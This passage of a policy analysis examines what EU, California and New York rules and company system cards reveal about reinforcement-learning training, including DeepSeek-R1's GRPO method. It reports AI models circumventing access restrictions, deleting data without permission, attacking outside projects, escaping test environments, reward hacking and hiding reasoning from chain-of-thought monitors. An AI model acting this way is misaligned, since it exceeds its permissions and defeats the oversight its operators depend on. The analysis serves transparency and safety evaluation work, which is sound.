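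In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also says it plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how Anthropic allocates its compute. They could also look up what a training run had rewarded instead of relying on Anthropic's written reports. Jurkovic and colleagues did not have this level of access, and they expect METR's future work to have different terms. Public disclosure would still depend on the redaction rights, which in METR's November assessment covered everything that was not already public.

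## What the law requires companies to say about training

Companies cannot change their legal obligations the way OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all changed their own frameworks. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to record how they train their models and to show that record to regulators. California and New York require public reports, but a company can complete them without mentioning training. EU regulators can therefore know about a new training method that the public doesn't know about.

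### The EU's technical documentation

The AI Act requires every company that provides a general-purpose AI model to write technical documentation covering its training and testing, and to keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. The company must give this documentation on request to a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models.

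*Annex XI* of the Act, as copied by the Future of Life Institute, lists the minimum contents, including training methodologies and techniques, the key design choices with the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". In a model trained by RL, that last item most naturally means the reward. Where applicable, providers of models with systemic risk must also describe how they adapt them, "including alignment and fine-tuning". Companies must provide all this only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so they can argue about how much detail is required.

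The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way of complying. A company that doesn't follow it has to demonstrate compliance by other means. The Code's template, the *Model Documentation Form*, has one entry for the training process (about 400 words) and another for the reasons behind the main choices (about 200 words).

The form's sample answer describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and then trains on a dataset of human preferences. That would fit a chatbot from before o1. A company that described an RL stage in the same detail would say where the reward came from, but not whether the grader could read the chain of thought. The form also has space for only one training compute total, so it doesn't show how large the RL stage was. The AI Office receives this total to two significant figures. National authorities receive only its order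 of magnitude, which an RL stage that added 5% would rarely change.

The AI Office can request additional information, so it could find out what a grader was able to read. But under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. An official would therefore probably need some reason to suspect that the grader mattered before asking about it.

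Companies must update the form when they release new versions of a model, and keep the old forms for ten years after the model goes on the market. An official could compare two forms to track changes in method. The duty applies whether or not the change made the model more dangerous.

Downstream developers, who build products on another company's model, receive some of the information in the form, such as the type of architecture and how the company cleaned its data, but neither of the entries on training. They can request anything else they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the company normally has 14 days to provide it, though it may still protect its trade secrets. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing information from the form but doesn't require it.

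### The safety Model Report

Companies whose models pose systemic risk must write a second document. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter.

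Under that chapter, a company must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, even if the office hasn't asked for one. The report must describe at a high level how the company developed the model, "including its training method and data", and how the method and data differ from those of its other models on the market. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the three companies' own frameworks contain a duty like this.

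Several other parts of the report can reveal a change in training. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a company to describe the techniques it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months, so the AI Office may learn of a method before the company uses it. The company must also explain the limitations of its safety measures. The Code gives the example that training a model on examples of bad behavior may make later bad behavior harder to identify.

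The company must also report developments that materially change the risks. The Code's examples include newly discovered scaling laws, more efficient architectures, and a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans. Legibility is narrower than monitorability, but the Code gives it only as an example of information needed to judge whether safeguards work. The fact that a grader read the chain of thought would also be information of that kind.

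The main weakness of the Model Report is that its description of training only has to be "high-level". The Code sets no minimum length, so a company could argue that "reinforcement learning with an improved reward model" is enough. However, the company can't redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it.

### Confidentiality and the summary of training data

| EU document | What it contains about training | Who receives it |
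|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | The training process, the reasons for the main choices and total compute | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Parts of the form for downstream developers | Data types, sources and cleaning, but not the method | Downstream developers |
| Model Report | The training method and how it differs from other models' | The AI Office |
| Summary of the Model Report | No required description of the method | The public, if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
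| Summary of training content | The data, but not the method | The public |

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the principle behind this arrangement as sending sensitive information to narrower audiences under confidentiality. *Article 78*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the officials who receive it to protect trade secrets, request only what is strictly necessary and delete the data when they no longer need it. They may share it with regulators outside the EU only under agreements that keep it confidential. An official who learned that a company had started CoT grading could therefore ask questions or demand changes, but probably couldn't warn outside researchers if the company treated its reward design as a trade secret.

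The public version of the Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safety and security measures. The company may remove sensitive commercial information. If it relies on training as a safety measure, for example to make the model refuse dangerous requests, it would have to mention that training in general terms, but it wouldn't have to describe the reinforcement learning that made the model more capable.

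The Act requires every company to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". This summary covers only the data, not the training method. The Commission's template has categories for data sources, including publicly available datasets, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. Two companies could train on the same data, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with RL, and publish identical summaries. If a new RL method needed new data, the summary might mention the data but not what the model was rewarded for.

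The Commission can amend Annex XI as technology develops, without a new Act. For example, it could add an item on what each grader can read. Regulators would then know more, but the information would still be confidential.

### California and New York

California's law, the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, as well as the company's website and a way to contact it. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators,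 and other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this information satisfies the reporting requirement.

Nothing on this list is about training. The law mentions RL only in its definition of a frontier model, which counts the compute used for fine-tuning and RL as well as for the original training run. If a company used $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations for pretraining and $2 \times 10^{25}$ for RL, the total would be $1.1 \times 10^{26}$, and the RL stage would bring the model under the law. A more efficient method can keep a model outside the law, because the definition excludes models trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, however capable they are.

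Companies may redact their reports where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed text for five years. As with Anthropic's Risk Reports, these rules don't cover a method that the company never wrote about.

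The law is more useful when a company chooses to write about training. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. For example, a company could face a penalty of up to $1 million if it claims that its monitor is reliable because no grader has ever seen the chain of thought, and knows this is false. A large developer must also comply with its own published framework, so a promise there to keep graders away from the chain of thought would become legally binding. Outsiders therefore have some reason to trust such statements, but the legal risk also gives companies a reason not to make them.

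Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. Employees who manage the risk of serious incidents may report a violation to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation. That protection matters because people outside the company would find it very hard to detect a false statement about a grader.

New York's RAISE Act will add little, because amendments brought it close to California's law. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same compute threshold and transparency report deadline as in California. The report is also due for substantially modified models. The contents listed in Morrison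 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* include the release date and intended uses but not the training method, and companies may redact trade secrets. One difference is that a new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the law alongside the attorney general, according to Davis Polk.

### The companies' compliance documents

On December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before California's law took effect, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the plan covers how Anthropic evaluates and reduces risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident.

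In the same announcement, Anthropic proposed federal rules under which companies would publish system cards summarizing their tests, results and safety measures, and update them after substantial modifications. It didn't list training methods among the contents, so the public would learn roughly as much about them as it does under California's law.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code requires. It treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as the same report under different names. But the EU report must describe the training method and the California report must be public, so the two can be identical only if OpenAI publishes its description of training. More likely, OpenAI publishes the system card and gives the AI Office a fuller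 document.

OpenAI's rules for updating the Model Report are narrower than the Code's. Under the Code, a company must send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. One exception is a model whose capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (such as the tools it can use) have all stayed the same. OpenAI promises only to "determine whether to update" the report every six months, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. If a model learned to hide its intentions while its capabilities stayed the same, OpenAI's exception would cover it but the Code's six-month exception wouldn't, because the model's propensities would have changed.

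California also requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified" enough for a new transparency report. OpenAI's document contains no explicit test for this. The closest passages are its rule for EU Model Reports, which gives further post-training as an example of a reason to update, and a statement that OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. The omission is significant because this decision determines whether the public gets a new report.

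A company could write clearer triggers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for complying with the EU and California rules, proposes lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute and after every post-training phase. The compute trigger resembles the 2x trigger that OpenAI dropped in 2025. The post-training trigger would require tests after a new RL stage even if nobody had noticed a change in capability.

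### A new RL method between two versions

Suppose a company used $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train a model that it sells in Europe, California and New York. It goes back to the same pretrained model and applies a new RL algorithm with a different source of reward. The new version scores 14 percentage points higher on the company's tests for dangerous abilities. The company approves the paperwork on Friday, January 29, 2027, and releases the new version on Monday, February 1.

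For EU purposes, this is still the same model. METR quotes Commission guidelines under which everything a company develops from one large pretraining run is part of a single model's life cycle. The company therefore has to update its Model Report rather than write a new one. The Code lists a material change in capabilities through further post-training as a reason to update, and a 14-point gain should qualify.

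| Filing | Deadline | Must it describe the new RL method? | Who can read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | Finished before February 1 and sent by February 5 | Yes, at a high level | The AI Office |
| EU documentation form | No fixed date, but current when officials request it | Yes, in about 400 words, plus the reasons | The AI Office and national authorities |
| EU summary of training content | Depends on whether the data changed | No | The public |
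| California and New York transparency reports | February 1, if the model is "substantially modified" | No | The public |

The updated Model Report must describe the training method again and include a changelog. The company should also compare the new method with the old one. The Code requires a comparison with other "models", and its glossary generally treats each version as a separate model in comparisons.

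The AI Office may still learn about the method after customers have started using the new version. The company must finish the update before release, but has five business days after approving the update to send it to the AI Office. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may take up to 15 more business days, until February 26. It would have to send an interim report without delay, but that report could leave out the training method and cover only the reasons for accepting the risk and any material changes to the overall risks.

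In the United States, the company could publish a system card with the new test results without explaining what caused the gain. If the new method made a safeguard described in the company's published framework unreliable, and the company changed the framework as a result, California law would require it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The public would be most likely to learn about the method from that justification, but the company could word it vaguely.

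The outcome is less certain if the company keeps the old algorithm, lets the grader read the chain of thought, and gets the same test scores as before. The company must update its Model Report if it has good reason to think that the model's behavior has materially changed or that its case for accepting the risk is weaker. If it hasn't noticed any problem, it might not send an update. It should still revise the documentation form because the training process has changed, but it could leave the grader out of its 400 words. In California, it could decide that the model isn't substantially modified and publish nothing.

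### Enforcement and the federal bills

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Next Web reported in August 2026 that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that is a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million per violation.

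The Commission's best-known inquiries so far concern containment rather than training. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

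Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model does exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If a broad reading of that exclusion prevails, a company could test a new training method internally for months, and the EU's documentation duties would apply to the resulting model only once the company sold it.

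By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of these measures would require companies to publish their training methods, although they could give officials a reason to ask about those methods.

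How much officials would learn about training depends on the bill. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the regulator might want to know how the company trained it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might be able to check what a training run rewards. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a state could still require companies to publish a description of their training methods.

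## How system cards describe the training of reasoning models

A system card is the obvious place for the public to look up how a company trained a model, since California doesn't require the information and the EU keeps it confidential. The cards' omissions are easiest to see in comparison with a detailed account of how a reasoning model was trained. The best-known is DeepSeek's report on R1, which the company released in January 2025 and later published in *Nature*.

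### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the simpler one, by applying RL to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first. The team suspected that imitating human reasoning would keep the model from finding better ways to reason.

The grader was a set of rules. A program compared the model's final answers to math problems with the known answers, and a compiler ran its code for programming problems against prepared tests. The model also earned a format reward for putting its reasoning between two markers, which separated it from the answer. The rewards for correctness and format had equal weight, and neither depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned graders for these tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale RL. This is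 called reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the grader was meant to measure.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. The model's responses also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had not taught it to do so.

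DeepSeek presents this as evidence that RL can produce strong reasoning without human examples, but an appendix to the report weakens the claim somewhat. The base model's pretraining data contained so much math and code that the model had already seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". Some web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Because DeepSeek described the data, readers can object that RL may have mostly strengthened reasoning the base model had already picked up from it.

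### The GRPO algorithm

DeepSeek trained both models with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second neural network to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, so it takes a lot of memory and computing power. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares several attempts at the same question.

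For a question $x$, the model writes $G$ attempts $o_1, \dots, o_G$, and the grader gives them the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The "advantage" of an attempt is its distance from the group's average score, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise the following quantity, averaged over many questions:

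$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big).$$

Here $\rho_i = \pi_\theta(o_i \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid x)$ compares how likely the current model is to write attempt $i$ with how likely the version that actually wrote it was. The two differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and used them for 16 successive updates. The "clip" function limits how far $\rho_i$ can count. The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, with weight $\beta$ and

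$$D_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid x)} - 1.$$

DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question. Suppose 4 are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$ and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, so the model learns a lot from a rare success. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

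The limits were loose. In the first RL stage for R1, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, so a correct attempt could become up to 11 times as likely before the formula stopped rewarding further increases. The drift penalty was small, with $\beta = 0.001$. If the current model is twice as likely as the reference model to write an attempt, $D_i$ is about 0.19 and the penalty is about 0.0002, compared with an advantage of 1.73. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so after the first 400 steps the penalty no longer measured drift from the starting model.

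The reasoning affects the formula only through the scores. Suppose a company adds a grader that reads the chain of thought and takes half a point off one of the four correct attempts because of something written there. The advantage of that attempt falls from 1.73 to 0.71, and the advantage of the other three rises to 1.98. The model will tend to avoid that kind of reasoning, although the algorithm is the same. A company could therefore name its algorithm, and even publish the formula, without revealing whether it had started grading the chain of thought.

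### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at general writing. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages after pretraining:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. RL on reasoning tasks, with rule-based rewards and a new reward for keeping to one language.
3. More supervised fine-tuning, on selected outputs of the model mixed with other material such as writing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, puts the total at about 800,000 examples.
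4. RL on all kinds of requests, with learned graders for helpfulness and safety as well as the rules.

DeepSeek tested the model after every stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of chat answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

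The last stage improved the chat score by more than 25 points and the math score by less than 2. An evaluator with only the final scores could not have told which stage produced which ability.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness grader on 66,000 pairs of answers, which DeepSeek-V3 had compared four times each. This grader evaluated only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety grader, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, evaluated the reasoning too. The language reward measured the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly reduced performance but kept it because people preferred readable reasoning.

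DeepSeek used the learned graders only in the last 400 of the fourth stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. An evaluator who knows this has reason to check whether R1's chat answers earn higher scores from a grader than their helpfulness to users warrants.

The report also lists the total cost of training, and its settings let outsiders estimate how large the RL was. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, or about 5.3 million attempts. The maximum length was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 tokens after that. Even if every attempt had reached the maximum, the model would have written about 211 billion tokens, which is 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in the base model's pretraining. Epoch AI had estimated that R1's RL cost about 20% as much as pretraining. For that to be true of R1-Zero,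 each RL token would have to cost at least 14 times as much as a pretraining token. Epoch's estimate looks high, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because generating text is less efficient than training on existing text and R1 had its own RL stages.

In the report, DeepSeek describes the pretraining data as ordinary web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, but doesn't identify the websites or books. Its description of R1's first RL stage includes the learning rate, batch size and other settings, but not the number of steps. The report's main discussion of safety is short. In a more detailed supplement, DeepSeek acknowledges that attackers can get R1 to write plans for making explosives, and it rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the level of GPT-4o from May 2024.

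### A checklist for system cards

DeepSeek's report suggests eight items to look for in a system card: the training data, the stages, the algorithm, the source of the reward, what the graders can see, the share of computing power used for RL, the architecture, and what has changed since the last model.

It would be unfair to expect a system card to contain everything in the R1 report, which DeepSeek wrote partly so that other researchers could build on the method. OpenAI introduced the o1 card as an outline of its safety work. An evaluator can mostly do without the full training recipe, which includes the exact algorithm, settings and datasets.

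The other items matter more to testers and take little space. For R1, three sentences could list the rule-based, learned and language rewards and what each grader read. Someone designing a monitor could then see that safety training may have discouraged R1 from writing down dangerous thoughts.

The next table applies the checklist to three OpenAI cards and the R1 report. OpenAI's cards are useful for comparison over time because they have had a section called "Model data and training" since o1. Entries for these cards describe that section unless they name another.

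| Item | o1 (September 2024) | GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Public, partnership and in-house data, with a few examples | Three broad sources, and the aims of filtering | "Diverse datasets", filtered | 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, plus the size of the grader datasets |
| Stages | Pretraining and RL | RL | RL | Pretraining, then fine-tuning and RL twice each |
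| Algorithm | Only "reinforcement learning" | Only "reinforcement learning" | Only "reinforcement learning" | GRPO, with formula and settings |
| Source of the reward | No | No | Alignment section: penalties for cheating and unauthorized actions | Rules, two learned graders and a language measure |
| What graders see | No | No | Monitorability section: a hedged statement | Yes, for each grader |
| RL's share of compute | No | No | No | Enough settings for a rough estimate |
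| Architecture | No | No | No | Mixture of experts, 671 billion parameters |
| Changes since the last model | Safety section: a move to slower, "more deliberate reasoning" | Safety section: new training for coding agents | Several sections: new alignment and robustness training, in general terms | Yes, with results after each stage |

(A mixture of experts is a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek's uses 37 billion of its 671 billion.)

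OpenAI's training sections therefore address two or three of the eight items, and only briefly. For Astra, OpenAI gives more facts about training in other sections, where a reader has to search for them.

### Almost the same paragraphs for two years

OpenAI has reused much of the wording in its training sections. Its o3 card of April 2025 begins by comparing o3 with the company's other o-series models, then states that OpenAI trained the model on "diverse datasets" from the public internet, from third-party partners, and from users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published 15 months later, begins with nearly the same sentence, differing mainly in the model's name and the absence of "o-series".

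The cards in between follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, has the same opening. The paragraph on reasoning in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* and *GPT-5.5* cards is identical to the one in the GPT-5.6 card.

Parts of that paragraph go back to o1. In September 2024, OpenAI wrote that its models learn to "refine their thinking process, try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes", and the same words appear in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Another part has become slightly more cautious. In the o1 card, OpenAI described reasoning as "ensuring" that the models act in line with its safety expectations, but by GPT-5.6 it described reasoning only as "helping" them do so.

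The section has also become shorter. It had about 350 words for o1, about 180 for GPT-5.6 and 110 for Astra, not counting notes on how to compare test scores. The data paragraph shrank from 96 words for GPT-5.6 to 23 for Astra, and it no longer mentions where the data came from. The EU's confidential form has room for about 600 words on the training method alone.

The lost detail was not very informative. For example, OpenAI wrote in the o1 card that its partnership data included "paywalled content, specialized archives" and other specialized datasets, which gives a general idea of the data but wouldn't help anyone test the model. More seriously, readers can't use the section to find out what has changed. The training sections for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 don't differ in any way that matters, so an evaluator who compared them couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept its method or replaced it.

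OpenAI did change its training during this period. Its *GPT-5* card introduced "safe-completions", which the company called its latest approach to safety training. Earlier models had needed extra instructions to stop them from overwriting users' files, but OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid this without such instructions. It disclosed that change in the card's section on tests of destructive actions. The unchanged paragraphs are accurate, but only because they are general enough to fit almost any reasoning model.

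### Where the cards are detailed

According to the Astra card's table of contents, the training section begins on page 6 and the next section on page 7. OpenAI gives much more space to alignment, on pages 20 to 43, and monitorability, on most of pages 43 to 70.

In one test, OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in a work environment where a warning or an access restriction blocked their task. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of the runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its employees and let each model write the next turn. A monitor flagged 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without permission.

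OpenAI also reports unfavorable results. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects outside the challenge, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute noted that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which makes the result harder to interpret.

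Some of the most useful facts about training are in these sections because OpenAI needed them to explain the tests. OpenAI built the test with warnings and restrictions after Astra had finished training, so the better score can't come from training on that test. In its jailbreak tests, where prompts try to get past a model's safety training, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. For the test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that it had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks but had not built training tasks to resemble the test.

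Every evaluator wants to know whether a company trained the model on something close to the test. OpenAI can answer with one sentence of this kind per test, without revealing anything about the training recipe. It published some of these clarifications only on September 9, six days after the release, so people who read the card on the first day had less basis for judging the scores.

The card also briefly describes how OpenAI trained Astra's values. The company had the model work through many examples of how the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, applies in realistic situations. It also taught the model to recognize signs of a mental health crisis and to resist instructions hidden in web pages or files. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says it added new protections for users under 18 to post-training and continued to train the model against GPT-Red, an automated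 attacker. In an August addition to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had described GPT-Red as a model trained by RL to keep finding new attacks.

OpenAI is fairly open about the training that makes its models safer but, for obvious commercial reasons, says very little about the training that makes them more capable. The two can't be separated completely, because RL on coding or math can change how a model behaves and how readable its reasoning is.

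### A safety problem that readers can't diagnose

In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that Astra was better than earlier models at controlling its own chain of thought, which makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. In some tests, Astra wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor would read it, and it occasionally escaped detection that way. Astra could also do harder tasks without writing any reasoning. According to OpenAI, tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of tasks a model can handle this way may have grown about tenfold.

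OpenAI reports that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during RL, which had not happened in the same way with previous models. RL is therefore a plausible cause, but OpenAI was still investigating when it published the card. It thought that direct grading of the reasoning was probably not responsible. It was also "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not explain the difference, though it didn't describe the architecture or say whether it had changed. The increase was correlated with Astra's improved ability to work without written reasoning.

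Outside researchers can do little to help with this investigation because OpenAI does not disclose in the training section whether it spent more compute on RL for Astra than for GPT-5.6, rewarded shorter responses, or used new kinds of tasks. With R1, by contrast, researchers can see when DeepSeek raised the limit on response length and that performance jumped at the same step. They can also repeat parts of the training on smaller models to test an explanation.

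OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the problem prominently, including in the overview at the start of the card. However, it offers its remarks on graders and architecture as possible explanations for a bad test result, and it would have had less reason to include them if the result had been good. A fixed list of questions would produce the same kinds of information for every model and let readers compare models before a problem appeared.

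OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still has a section called "Model Data and Training". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card and covers what Mowshowitz considered new and important. Its 20 headings include one on safety training and one on how hard the model is to monitor, but none on the "Model Data and Training" section. He highlights OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests and shows more signs of recognizing that it is being tested. He also expects chain-of-thought monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, if it hasn't already. If he is right, it is becoming more important to know what happens during RL.

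### Facts about Astra outside its card

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), prepared for the EU and dated the day before Astra's release, states that Astra "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model." The training section of Astra's system card omits this fact, although it would fit there easily and an evaluator would want to know it when deciding how far to rely on an older model's results.

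The same summary covers the types and quantities of training data, which may be why OpenAI shortened the data paragraph in the card. If so, the information may still be public, but readers now have to know about the summary to find it. The summary also applies to all later releases in the model's life cycle, so OpenAI may not have to write a new one for each update.

At the launch, OpenAI also announced that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. The number of GPUs isn't enough to calculate the training compute, which also depends on the type of chip, the length of the run and how efficiently OpenAI used the hardware. Readers also can't tell from it how much of the compute went into RL.

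### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Other companies' practices may differ from OpenAI's. Mowshowitz called the GPT-5.6 card a "light read" and wrote that Anthropic's cards contain many things that OpenAI's lack (Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*), though he was comparing the cards as a whole, not just what they say about training. Anthropic also discusses its training processes in its Risk Reports, which have no counterpart at OpenAI.

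Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes a more systematic comparison. Its Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. The models assessed include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

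For each indicator, the Index gives a question, the company's disclosure with its source, a judgment, and an example of an answer that would earn the point. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* begins with 29 indicators on data and computing power, and OpenAI earned one point out of 29:

| Subject | Number of indicators | OpenAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| How the company acquires or generates data, and from whom | 12 | 1 |
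| How it processes the data, and why | 3 | 0 |
| Size, languages and subjects of the data | 3 | 0 |
| Outside access to the data, and whether others could recreate the dataset | 2 | 0 |
| Compute, training time, hardware and provider | 5 | 0 |
| Energy, carbon emissions and water | 3 | 0 |
| How the company divides compute among its teams | 1 | 0 |

OpenAI earned its point by naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. For most of the other indicators, the entry is "Not disclosed". OpenAI submitted its own report to the Index, so these gaps probably aren't oversights by researchers.

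The opening sentence of o3's training section scored zero. The Index asks which methods a company uses to acquire data, such as crawling the web, licensing data or generating it with other models. It judged that the sentence described some methods but left the exact ones unclear. OpenAI's sentences on filtering also scored zero because the Index found that they contained "no substantive information". OpenAI used almost the same text for GPT-5.6 and a shorter version for Astra, so those training sections would score no higher by the same standard.

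A company could get a full score on these indicators without answering the main questions about RL. The Index awards a point for disclosing the total compute of the final training run, added up over all stages and rounded to one significant figure, which doesn't require revealing how much of it went into RL. Together, the 29 indicators cover the data and part of the compute on the checklist, but not the algorithm or what the graders read. DeepSeek's report gives a formula for the RL algorithm, but its statement that the pretraining data is mostly Chinese and English would be too vague for the language indicator, which requires percentages.

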